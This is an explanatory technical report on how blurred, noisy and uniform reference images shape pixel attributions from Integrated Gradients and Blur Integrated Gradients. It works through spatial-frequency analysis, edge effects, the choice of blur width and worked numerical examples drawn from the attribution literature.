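# Blurred and noisy reference images in image attribution

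## What a reference image does in attribution

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the brightness values of the pixels in a picture and returns a score for each category it has learned, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". Attribution divides one such score among the pixels or regions of the picture, giving each a number for how much it contributed. Developers use these numbers to find out whether a model relies on the object itself or on its surroundings. A retina specialist can use them to check which spots in a photograph of the eye influenced a predicted disease grade. The numbers usually appear as a heatmap.

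Most attribution methods work by comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to everyday reasoning about causes. When people blame an outcome on something, they consider, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. For an image model, an actual image has to represent that absence. This is the reference image, which the literature mostly calls the baseline.

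### Why a model needs a value for every pixel

One cannot delete a pixel from an image model's input the way one can delete a word from a sentence. The model takes a fixed list of numbers, and most models need the whole list to produce any output, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 entries. Setting the missing entries to zero does not solve the problem, because zero represents black, which is a colour that real objects have.

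Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, explain why convolutional networks cannot simply ignore part of an image. These networks slide small filters across the image, and each filter combines the values of neighbouring pixels, so every pixel needs a value. Practitioners therefore fill the removed region with something they hope is meaningless, such as black, a random colour, noise or a blurred copy of the region. However, the fill itself can affect the prediction. When the team blacked out patches in a picture of a flatworm, a standard convolutional network gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", whichever patches they chose. Those answers fit the pattern of black squares better than the worm. Such an image is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training images, and the model's response to it may not reflect missing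 information at all.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process the patches as a set, so Jain and colleagues could remove some patches without needing a reference image. In all other networks, or when removing only part of a patch, a reference has to stand in for the missing pixels.

### Replacing regions, or following gradients

Perturbation methods replace part of the image with the corresponding part of the reference, run the model again and record the change in the score. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes using a constant colour, noise or blur as the replacement. Some methods test one region at a time, while others, including Fong and Vedaldi's, search for a mask that specifies how strongly to replace each part of the image.

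Gradient methods start from the gradient of the score, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient at the input alone is a poor explanation. Fong and Vedaldi observe that for a linear classifier it is the same for every image. It can also be zero even when the input affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input model whose output equals the input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although the output would fall to 0 if the input were 0.

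The remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the reference to the input. Write x for the input, r for the reference and F for the score under study. A path γ is a sequence of images that begins at r when α = 0 and arrives at x when α = 1. The attribution to pixel i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at γ(α)) · (dγᵢ/dα) dα

At every stage of the path one multiplies the sensitivity of the score to pixel i by the speed at which pixel i is changing, and then adds up the products. Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, takes the straight line γ(α) = r + α(x − r). Each pixel then moves from its reference value to its final value at the constant speed xᵢ − rᵢ, which can come out in front of the integral:

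IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at r + α(x − r)) dα

With a black reference, the path is the picture brightening from black. In the flat-topped example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so IG gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced images along the path approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value.

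All path methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(r). By the chain rule, the products for all pixels at a given stage add up to the rate at which F changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. The sum therefore depends only on the two endpoints. Completeness is a useful check on the calculation, since a mismatch means that the steps are too coarse, but it does little to single out the right explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that one prediction must be divided among many pixels, each with an unknown share, so infinitely many divisions satisfy the equation.

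### What the reference contributes to the numbers

A model with two pixels makes the role of the reference visible. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the score be F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5. The input has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.1, which gives a score of 2.7. Against a black reference the first pixel receives 3 × (0.8 − 0) = 2.4 and the second −2 × (0.1 − 0) = −0.2. Other uniform references give other answers:

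| Reference (both pixels) | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum | F(x) − F(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 − 0.5 |
| Mid-grey, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 − 1.0 |
| Light grey, 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 − 1.3 |
| White, 1 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 − 1.5 |

Every row uses the same model and picture, and completeness holds in each. But the first pixel receives all of the attribution in one row and a negative attribution in another.

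In a linear model, the path from the reference to the image does not affect the attribution. The gradient for pixel i is a constant weight wᵢ, so the path formula reduces to wᵢ times the total change in the pixel, or wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). For a given linear model and image, the attribution therefore depends only on the reference. A path that brightens the first pixel completely before changing the second gives the same result as the straight line. A perturbation method that replaces a single pixel with its reference value also gives this result. Ancona and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that, for linear models, single-pixel replacement agrees with several gradient methods when the reference is zero.

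Real networks are not linear, so the choice of reference and the choice of path both matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the model F = x₁x₂ with both pixels at 1. With a black reference, IG attributes ½ to each pixel. With a reference whose first pixel is 1 and whose second is 0, it attributes the whole score to the second pixel. The black reference gives this same result if the path brightens the first pixel fully before the second. While the first pixel brightens, x₂ is still 0, so the score does not change and the first pixel's attribution is 0.

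### The colour that receives no credit

The light-grey row of the table has a zero for the pixel with the larger weight. In IG the factor xᵢ − rᵢ multiplies the whole integral, so a pixel that has the same colour as the reference gets an attribution of exactly zero, however strongly the score depends on it. Perturbation methods have the same problem, because replacing a black pixel with black doesn't change the image.

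*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the effect of a black reference image on a photograph of a killer whale, which the convolutional network Inception V4 classifies correctly. The heatmap leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked, although people rely heavily on them to identify the animal. Nearly black pixels also receive little credit. For the same accumulated gradient, a pixel of brightness 0.05 receives one eighteenth of the credit of a pixel of brightness 0.9.

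Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black reference image because it contains no objects, usually gets a score near zero, and can give cleaner pictures of edges. Sturmfels and colleagues concede that features matching the reference's colour get zero credit by definition, which is desirable when those features are missing. The difficulty is that the same value can mean either that a feature is missing or that it really has that value. They compare this to a medical model in which a blood sugar of zero stands for "not known". A patient whose blood sugar really was zero would be dying, but the model's attribution to blood sugar would still be zero. The defence of black therefore holds only when black carries no meaning in the picture, and in photographs it often does. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds the objection that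 an all-black image is a statistical outlier for most trained models.

Choosing another colour moves the problem to pixels of that colour. A white reference gives no credit to the whale's white patches, and Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, make the same point about constant references in general. Sturmfels and colleagues instead tried setting each reference pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from the original pixel's value, so that no pixel matches its reference. The result is in effect a crude negative of the photograph, and they objected that it still holds a great deal of information about the original.

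A reference image can score near zero for a class and still contain recognisable content. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, though the picture still shows a microscope. A usable reference must differ from the input in colour and contain no recognisable content.

### Blur and noise

Blur and noise are the two standard attempts to meet both demands. Their effects are easiest to describe in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies from place to place. Stripes that repeat every 100 pixels have a low frequency, 0.01 cycles per pixel. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next have a frequency of 0.5, the highest a pixel grid can hold. Any image is a sum of wave patterns that differ in frequency, direction and strength. In the whale photograph, the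 broad patches of black and white are mostly low frequencies, fine ripples on the water are high ones, and a sharp outline combines many. Spatial frequency suits attribution because, as Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan argue in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), single pixels are never influential by themselves. The information is almost always in edges, textures and other patterns that span many pixels.

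Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, in pixels, is the blur width σ. A pixel at distance σ from the centre counts about 61% as much as the centre, one at 2σ about 14%, and one at 3σ about 1%. This averages out fine variation while preserving coarser variation, and a larger σ removes more. Fong and Vedaldi blur with σ up to 10, and Sturmfels and colleagues use 20 in their tests.

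With a blurred reference, the factor xᵢ − rᵢ becomes the difference between a pixel and its local average. A black pixel next to a white patch can now receive credit because it differs from its reference, but one deep inside a large black area still cannot, because its surroundings are also black. Blur therefore removes the blind spot for one colour but weakens the response wherever the image is smooth, which Sturmfels and colleagues describe as a bias towards high-frequency information. Blur also fails Covert and colleagues' test for removing information, which requires that the model's output no longer depend on the removed values. A uniform colour meets this requirement, but a blurred region does not because it is an average of those values.

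Noise also passes this test if its values are unrelated to the picture. In a uniform noise reference, each pixel is drawn independently, with every value in the valid range equally likely. In Gaussian noise, the draws follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation sets how widely they scatter. Fong and Vedaldi fill regions with Gaussian noise, whereas Sturmfels and colleagues centre their Gaussian reference on the input image, so it retains traces of the picture when the scatter is small. Because neighbouring draws are independent, noise that is unrelated to the picture varies at both fine and coarse scales and has none of the picture's smooth areas. No colour is consistently denied credit, but a pixel can still miss out by chance when its reference value is close to its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single uniform draw has a 5% chance of landing within 0.05 of a black pixel's value and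 a 10% chance for a mid-grey pixel. The usual remedy is to average the attributions over many draws.

Blur and noise also have uses beyond the single reference image. Blur Integrated Gradients, for instance, sums gradients along a path of progressively less blurred copies of the input. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, observe that researchers have mostly judged a reference neutral because it means nothing to a human viewer. They add that references can lead to very different attributions even when they are also neutral for the network. Interpreting a heatmap made with blur or noise therefore requires knowing which shapes, textures and colours were missing from the reference and which remained.

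## What a blurred copy keeps and what it treats as absent

The simplest way to use blur in Integrated Gradients is to blur the input once, with a fixed width σ, and use the result as the reference. Only what the blur removes then counts as missing, because the rest is already present at the start of the path. Striped patterns make it easy to see what a blur removes and what it keeps, because blurring a pattern of a single spatial frequency changes only its contrast.

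### How much contrast survives

Take vertical stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Their period p is the distance in pixels from the middle of one bright stripe to the middle of the next. At horizontal position x the brightness is m + a·sin(2πx/p), where m is the average brightness and a is the strength of the stripes. Blurring averages this brightness over all horizontal offsets u, with the Gaussian weights

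g(u) = exp(−u²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The full blur also averages vertically, but that has no effect here because brightness doesn't change along a stripe. The weights add up to 1, so m stays as it is. The sine wave at offset u splits into two products:

sin(2π(x − u)/p) = sin(2πx/p)·cos(2πu/p) − cos(2πx/p)·sin(2πu/p)

The second product averages to zero, because offsets to the left and right have equal weights and opposite signs. In the first, sin(2πx/p) does not depend on u and comes out of the average. What remains is the weighted average of cos(2πu/p), a standard integral. The stripes therefore keep their position and period, and their contrast shrinks by the factor

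H = exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

*Dense scale selection over space, time and space-time* (2017) gives the same result as exp(−ω²s/2), where ω = 2π/p and s = σ². The result can also be derived from the diffusion equation, which Lindeberg (2023) uses as an equivalent definition of Gaussian blur in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*. Brightness spreads through the image like heat, with s as time, and the brightness at each point changes at a rate equal to half the local curvature. The curvature of a sine wave is −ω² times the wave itself, so the stripes fade exponentially with s, at the rate ω²/2.

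The table applies the formula to the two widths mentioned earlier, Fong and Vedaldi's 10 and Sturmfels and colleagues' 20.

| Period p (pixels) | Contrast left at σ = 10 | Contrast left at σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7% | below 0.001% |
| 30 | 11% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 45% | 4% |
| 100 | 82% | 45% |
| 150 | 92% | 70% |
| 200 | 95% | 82% |

Setting H to ½ and solving for p gives p = πσ√(2/ln 2), or about 5.3σ. A pattern therefore keeps half its contrast at a period of 53 pixels for σ = 10 and 107 pixels for σ = 20. One period covers a bright stripe and a dark one, so each stripe is about 53 pixels wide at σ = 20. At this blur, a pattern that alternates between light and dark once or twice across a 224-pixel-wide image keeps at least half its contrast in the supposedly empty reference.

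The cut-off is also gradual. The blur keeps a tenth of a pattern's contrast at a period of p ≈ 2.9σ and nine tenths at p ≈ 13.7σ. For σ = 20, these periods are 59 and 274 pixels, and patterns between them are partly missing from the blurred copy.

In photographs, the coarse patterns that survive blurring best are also the strongest before it. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), a pattern's strength falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency. By that rule, a photograph 224 pixels square keeps roughly a quarter of its brightness variance after a blur of σ = 10, and roughly a seventh after σ = 20.

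The formula describes continuous images, but it is also accurate for pixel images at these blur widths. Lindeberg found that Gaussian weights sampled at the pixel positions closely match the continuous theory once σ exceeds about 1 pixel. A more likely source of error is software that cuts off the Gaussian too close to its center. If a program computes a σ = 20 blur with a window only 21 pixels wide, the weights inside the window are almost equal, and the actual σ is about 6 pixels.

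### What is left when the reference is subtracted

IG multiplies the averaged gradient at each pixel by the input minus the blurred reference. For stripes, this difference has a fraction 1 − H of the original contrast. At σ = 20, that is nearly 100% for a period of 20 pixels, 96% for 50, 55% for 100 and 18% for 200. The average brightness m cancels. The difference is therefore a high-pass filtered copy of the input, meaning that it keeps the fine patterns and loses the coarse ones.

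At stage α of the straight line from the blurred copy to the original image, a stripe pattern has the fraction H + α(1 − H) of its full contrast, where H is the fraction that the blur keeps. With σ = 20, stripes with a 50-pixel period start at 4% and reach 52% halfway along, while stripes with a 200-pixel period start at 82% and reach 91%. All missing frequencies fade in together on this path, whereas Blur IG restores coarse patterns before fine ones. IG therefore computes its gradients on images in which the large shapes are nearly complete throughout, so there is little change in those shapes for it to credit.

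A small linear model illustrates how much a blurred reference can skew an explanation. Suppose the score is twice the contrast of a coarse pattern with a 200-pixel period, plus the contrast of a fine pattern with a 20-pixel period. The input contains both at a contrast of 1, so it scores 3. A uniform reference in the image's mean colour scores 0, so the attributions against it add up to 3, and the fine pattern accounts for a third of the total.

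When the reference is the input blurred with σ = 20, the coarse pattern keeps 82% of its contrast, so the reference scores 1.64 and the attributions add up to only 1.36. The fine pattern contributes 1.00 of this and the coarse pattern 0.36. This raises the fine pattern's share from a third to 74%, and at σ = 10 it is 91%. Completeness holds in every case. The rest of the coarse pattern's contribution is in F(r), which IG does not divide among the pixels.

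### A bright region beside a dark one

Photographs contain few pure stripes but many boundaries. Where a wide area of brightness 1 meets a wide area of brightness 0, the blur mixes the two near the boundary. At a distance d inside the bright area, the blurred value is the share of a bell curve that lies below d/σ standard deviations, so the difference between input and reference is the share above that point. The table compares this difference with the difference from a black reference.

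| Position | Input | Blurred reference | Input minus blurred | Input minus black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark side, 2σ from the edge | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Dark side, σ from the edge | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Dark side, at the edge | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Bright side, at the edge | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Bright side, σ from the edge | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Bright side, 2σ from the edge | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |

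With a black reference, every bright pixel differs from the reference by 1, however far it is from the boundary, and dark pixels can't receive any attribution. A blurred reference allows attribution on both sides, but only near the boundary. A bright pixel 2σ inside the boundary would need an averaged gradient about 22 times as large as that of a pixel at the edge to get the same attribution. At 3σ the factor is about 370, and in a flat area much further in, the attribution is practically zero whatever the gradient.

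The sign of the difference changes at the boundary, so a dark pixel gets positive credit when making it darker raises the score. The heatmaps in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* show the absolute value of each pixel's attribution, summed over its colour channels. In such heatmaps, a boundary with similar gradients on both sides appears as a single bright outline.

σ sets the width of the band, so the size of an object also matters. At the centre of a bright disc of radius R on a dark background, the difference between the image and its blurred copy is exp(−R²/2σ²). With σ = 20, this is 0.88 for a radius of 10 pixels, 0.61 for 20 and 0.04 for 50. An animal's eye can therefore receive nearly full credit over its whole area, while its flank, which is the same colour and just as important to the model's output, receives credit mainly along its outline.

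Blurring also changes a boundary less when the input is already blurred. Blurring an image twice is equivalent to blurring it once with the two variances added, which Lindeberg lists among the defining properties of Gaussian blur. If the photograph already has a blur of σ = 10 and the reference adds another 10, the reference has a total blur of σ ≈ 14.1. The largest difference between the photograph and the reference at the same light-dark boundary is then about 0.08, compared with 0.5 when the boundary is sharp in the photograph.

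This helps to explain a failure that Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) show with example heatmaps in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*. They ran IG with a blurred reference on photographs with added Gaussian or defocus blur, and the heatmaps were overly smooth and did not pick out meaningful features. Choi et al. attribute this partly to saturation, where the model's output flattens and gradients vanish. The small difference between input and reference would weaken the attributions even without saturation.

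### What stays hidden as the blur gets wider

Blurring leaves some content unchanged at any practical width, so that content doesn't differ between the image and the reference. The average colour is the clearest case, because it has frequency zero, where H is 1 for every σ. Blurring also preserves brightness that changes at a constant rate, as it nearly does in some clear skies. Each pixel's brighter neighbours on one side balance the darker ones on the other, so away from the image border the weighted average equals the pixel's own value and the difference is exactly zero.

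Large areas of colour behave like the bright region in the table. Software blurs the red, green and blue channels separately, so the middle of a large yellow lemon stays yellow in the reference. Even if a model recognises the lemon mainly by that yellow, IG would assign almost no attribution to the middle of the fruit. A black reference avoids this problem for yellow, because yellow has red and green values far from zero.

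A wider blur brings larger shapes into the explanation. The outline bands widen in proportion to σ and eventually meet inside the object. For the disc with a radius of 50 pixels, the difference at the centre rises from 0.04 at σ = 20 to 0.61 at σ = 50. However, the reference also loses more of its own structure as the blur widens, and looks more like a single colour.

Wang and colleagues state that as σ goes to infinity, the blurred image converges to its mean value over all locations. This is the mean colour of that image, unlike the dataset mean that some studies use as a reference. If the bright and dark regions of the earlier example are equal in area, the infinitely blurred reference is 0.5 everywhere. The image then differs from the reference by +0.5 throughout the bright region and −0.5 throughout the dark one, so the flat interiors can receive as much credit as the boundary.

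But the reference is now a uniform colour, so pixels of that colour again receive no attribution. In a picture that is 30% white and 70% black, the mean is 0.3. White pixels differ from it by 0.7 and black ones by −0.3, but a small grey object of brightness 0.3 would receive no attribution. When one object fills most of the frame, the mean is close to the object's own colour, so the reference suppresses attribution to a colour the user may want to ask about.

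The limit of a very wide blur also depends on how the software fills the area beyond the image's border, since much of the average comes from there. If the software mirrors the image at its edges, the limit is the image's mean. If it fills the outside with black, the whole reference fades to black, and overall brightness counts as missing too.

### Blur as a form of missing information

Fong and Vedaldi want a deletion to resemble a plausible imaging effect, because the meaning of an explanation depends on the kind of change made to the input. Blur meets this requirement because it resembles an out-of-focus photograph, while a black rectangle in the middle of a scene does not. They add that constant colours and noise create sharp colour contrasts more easily than blur does, and that networks can respond to those contrasts in ways unrelated to the missing object.

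Sturmfels and colleagues find the blurred reference attractive because it represents missing information in a way people find intuitive. On at least one benchmark, reported in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG also scored higher with a blurred reference than with an all-zero or mean-colour one.

A person may still recognise a killer whale in an out-of-focus photograph from its black and white shapes, and networks can use coarse shapes as well. When Wolff and colleagues blurred test images with σ = 2.5, which halves the contrast of patterns with a 13-pixel period, the accuracy of a large image model from the OpenCLIP project fell only from 78% to 72%. The test covered 16 broad categories, such as bear and bicycle, and most of the images had distortions of some kind.

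The same team used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the model classified an image by either cue, it followed the shape 60% of the time without blur and 96% with it. The second figure matches the average for human observers. The share kept rising as the blur increased. The experiment shows that removing fine detail can shift a model towards coarse shapes, which a blurred reference retains best and IG therefore credits least. It does not show that the model could still name objects in a typical reference image, because a blur of 2.5 is far milder than 10 or 20.

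Choi and colleagues object more generally that any fixed recipe for a reference treats features resembling the reference as irrelevant, even though they may matter to the model. For a blurred reference, these are smooth features. They instead compute a separate reference for each image and model. They change the model's weights slightly so that it becomes less confident in its answer, then search for a small change to the image that produces the same drop in confidence in the original model.

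Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards high frequencies. It might be harmless when the model relies on edges and textures, but we can't tell from the heatmap whether it does. A high-pass filtered photograph already looks like an outline drawing of the object, so multiplying it by almost any evenly spread gradients gives a picture that seems sensible.

An experiment in the same article shows how misleading such pictures can be. The team altered handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer, then trained a network that reached over 99% accuracy. An edge detector followed by smoothing highlighted the digits as a human would expect, without using the network. But the network relied heavily on the corner, as the team confirmed by removing it from the test images. For a blurred reference, a simple precaution is to display the input minus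 the reference beside the heatmap. If the two look alike, much of the apparent explanation may come from the blur filter.

### Choosing σ

There is little published advice on choosing σ. Fong and Vedaldi justified their value of 10 only by saying that it gives a significantly blurred image. Sturmfels and colleagues used 20 both for the reference and for a test that removes pixels by blurring them. They called these choices somewhat arbitrary and said that a fuller evaluation would compare many values.

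*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2022) gives the most explicit procedure for choosing the blur width, σ. Brocki and Chung used blur to remove pixels in a test of explanations, but the same choice arises for a reference image. A small σ creates almost no artefacts but removes hardly any information. Increasing σ removes more information but also makes the model more likely to respond to the blur itself, and a very large σ produces a nearly constant colour. Brocki and Chung blurred whole photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, at different widths. They chose σ = 14, requiring that the blur reduce the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to zero.

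This criterion is useful because it depends on the model rather than on a person's impression, but it is fairly weak. At σ = 14, patterns with a period of 75 pixels, a third of the width of the experiment's 224-pixel images, keep half their contrast. Zero accuracy means only that the correct category never comes first. Since many ImageNet categories are individual dog breeds, a network could fail to identify the breed while still scoring dogs above bridges. The score of the correct category, which IG divides up, could also remain well above its value for an empty image.

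A more direct check is to compute F(r) at several blur widths and compare it with the score of a uniform image of the same mean colour. If F(r) is higher, the reference still contains evidence for the category. If it is not, some evidence may still remain, because evidence against the category can cancel it out. The suitable width also depends on the category. Along the blurred path that Xu and colleagues used, the score for a steel arch bridge built up at wider blurs than that for a Maltese dog.

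The usefulness of a blurred reference also depends on how the model was trained. Choi and colleagues point out that models trained on artificially blurred images can be at least as confident in the blurred reference as in the original. F(x) − F(r) is then zero or negative, and so is the sum of the attributions, even for a category that the model recognises with confidence. A σ that worked for one network may therefore be useless for another with the same architecture.

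The effect of σ depends on the size of the image, because H depends only on the ratio of σ to p. Enlarging a picture from 224 to 896 pixels across makes every pattern in it four times as wide, so σ has to increase from 20 to 80 to remove the same content. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) equate σ = 4 on an image 100 pixels wide with 20/600 vision. Someone with 20/600 vision has to be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can make out at 600. Their formula increases σ in proportion to the image width, so on a 224-pixel image the same eyesight corresponds to σ ≈ 9, and σ = 20 corresponds to roughly 20/1340.

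Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to assumptions such as the reference, and that studies should report these assumptions. If the reference is blurred, a reader needs to know σ, the image width and how the borders were treated to work out which shapes the explanation could have credited.

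## Integrating gradients along a path of blurred images

Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) replaces the straight line with a path through scale space, the family of images made by applying different amounts of Gaussian blur to one picture. The path runs from a very blurred version to the sharp original.

### The algorithm

To compute Blur IG, a program blurs the image at a series of widths. At each width, it takes the gradient of the model's score with respect to the blurred image's pixels. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's change as the blur narrows to the next width, then adds up the products across all widths. If a pixel brightens from 0.42 to 0.45 in one step and its gradient is 2, that step adds 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 to its attribution.

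Xu and colleagues write the scale of the blur as α, but this report writes it as t because α already stands for the position along a path. Their Gaussian gives a pixel at horizontal offset u and vertical offset v the weight exp(−(u² + v²)/t) / (πt). The standard formula for a blur of width σ is exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²) / (2πσ²), so t = 2σ². They describe t as the variance of the Gaussian, but the variance in each direction is σ², which is half of t. Readers need this conversion to compare settings between articles. For example, a blur of σ = 20 has a scale of t = 800.

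With L(t) for the image blurred at scale t, the attribution to pixel i is

BlurIGᵢ = ∫ (∂F/∂Lᵢ at L(t)) · (dLᵢ/dt) dt, with t running from ∞ down to 0

This is the general path formula with L(t) as the path, so completeness holds. In practice the path starts at some largest scale T, and a sum over n steps replaces the integral:

BlurIGᵢ ≈ −(T/n) · Σₖ (∂F/∂Lᵢ at L(tₖ)) · (dLᵢ/dt at tₖ), with tₖ = kT/n and k = 1, …, n

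Xu and colleagues print the sum without the minus sign. The sum needs one because dLᵢ/dt is the rate at which a pixel changes as the blur increases, whereas the path runs towards less blur.

Xu and colleagues justify using a path with a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing. By this theorem, path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy four properties. The first is completeness. The second is that a pixel the model ignores gets zero attribution. The third is that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. The fourth is that changing a pixel's units or zero point, in both the model and the data, doesn't change the attributions. Every path has these properties, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer blurring. Xu and colleagues justify that choice with axioms about how blurring treats the features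 of an image.

### Why each step credits one band of frequencies

As the blur grows, the brightness at each point changes with σ² at half the rate of the local curvature. In two dimensions the curvature is the Laplacian ∇²L, the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Since t is twice σ², a unit of t is only half a unit of σ², and the rate halves again:

dL/dt = ¼ ∇²L

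A blurred image is the original z averaged with the Gaussian weights G, written G ∗ z. Taking the Laplacian after this averaging gives the same result as averaging with the Laplacian of the weights, so ∇²(G ∗ z) = (∇²G) ∗ z. Putting this into the integral gives the second form of the method:

BlurIGᵢ = ¼ ∫ (∂F/∂Lᵢ at L(t)) · ((∇²G) ∗ z)ᵢ dt, again from t = ∞ to 0

The filter ∇²G, called the Laplacian of Gaussian, is a classic edge and blob detector. Its weights are negative within √2·σ of the centre and positive beyond it, and they add up to zero. It therefore compares a pixel's immediate neighbourhood with the ring around it. When the blur narrows, a pixel that is brighter than its ring gets brighter, and a pixel in an evenly coloured area does not change.

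For stripes with a period of p pixels, where ω = 2π/p, the filter's response is proportional to ω²·exp(−ω²σ²/2). The factor ω² suppresses coarse patterns, which barely change in a small step. The exponential suppresses fine patterns, which stay blurred out until later in the path. The response peaks at ω = √2/σ, or a period of about 4.4σ. At σ = 3 the step mostly restores patterns with a period near 13 pixels, at σ = 6 near 27 pixels, and at σ = 20 near 89 pixels.

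The response stays above half its peak for periods from 2.7σ to 9.2σ, a band wide enough that similar blur widths restore much the same patterns. The next table splits the path into three stretches and gives the share of each pattern's contrast that returns in each stretch. The path begins at a blur wide enough to remove all four patterns.

| Period (pixels) | Before σ = 6 | From σ = 6 to 3 | From σ = 3 to 0 |
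|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 83% |
| 20 | 17% | 47% | 36% |
| 40 | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| 100 | 93% | 5% | 2% |

### Reading a profile over scale

Stopping the sum partway, at some width σ, gives a heatmap of the credit from all coarser scales. A series of such maps shows which parts of the picture mattered at which scale. Xu and colleagues do this for a photograph of a jackfruit, using the network Inception-ResNet-v2. The credit goes to the stem and the overall shape at wide blurs, and to the spiky texture of the skin at narrow ones.

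Summing a partial map over its pixels gives one number for each blur width σ. By completeness, this number equals the model's score on the image blurred at σ minus its score on the most blurred image. The curve over scale is then the model's score on progressively sharper copies, shifted by a constant, and running the model on blurred images is enough to draw it. Gradients are needed only to divide each rise in the score among the pixels.

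Such curves differ between categories. For "steel arch bridge", most of the attribution builds up between σ = 6 and σ = 3, and for "Maltese dog" between σ = 3 and σ = 0. Judging by the filter's peak, the bridge depends on patterns with periods of roughly 13 to 27 pixels and the dog on finer ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network needs fine detail to distinguish dog breeds. They point out that size alone doesn't explain the difference, since dogs and bridges appear at similar sizes in ImageNet photographs.

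However, a blurred image that no longer reveals the breed may still show a dog. At σ = 5 the network might divide its confidence among a dozen small white breeds, and the curve for the Maltese would stay low until the coat and face became sharp enough. To find the blur level at which the network recognises a dog, one would have to sum the scores of all the breeds.

A second example in the same article uses a convolutional network trained on AudioSet, a collection of clips with labels for 635 kinds of sound. The network's input is a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis and pitch along the other, and each image covers 0.96 seconds. For a recording of a violin, the network gives both labels, "music" and "violin". The explanations for the two labels disagreed, although they would be expected to agree if the network recognised music by recognising the violin. For "violin", the attributions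 in the upper half of the pitch range summed to a positive number, and those in the lower half to a negative one about a nineteenth as large. For "music", the signs were reversed and the two sums differed in size by a factor of about 33. In seven violin recordings taken together, low pitches also contributed positively to "music" and high pitches to "violin".

Pitch is a position in the spectrogram and is independent of spatial frequency. A high note can be a broad, smooth streak near the top of the image, which reappears early on the blur path. The violin result therefore shows where the evidence for two labels lies, which an ordinary heatmap method could also have shown. Only the bridge, dog and jackfruit examples use the scale dimension that Blur IG adds.

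### What the path changes

In a linear model, the path doesn't affect the attributions, so Blur IG and IG with the same blurred endpoint both attribute wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(T)) to pixel i. In the earlier linear example with a coarse and a fine pattern, the fine pattern therefore still receives 74% of the attribution when the path starts at σ = 20, even though the coarse pattern now reappears first.

The order matters when the patterns interact. Suppose the score is c × f, where c is the contrast of the coarse pattern and f is the contrast of the fine one, so the model responds only when both are present. The sharp image has c = f = 1 and scores 1, and every reference in the next table scores almost 0.

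| Method | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| IG from the mean colour | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IG from the image blurred with σ = 20 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Blur IG from σ = 20 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

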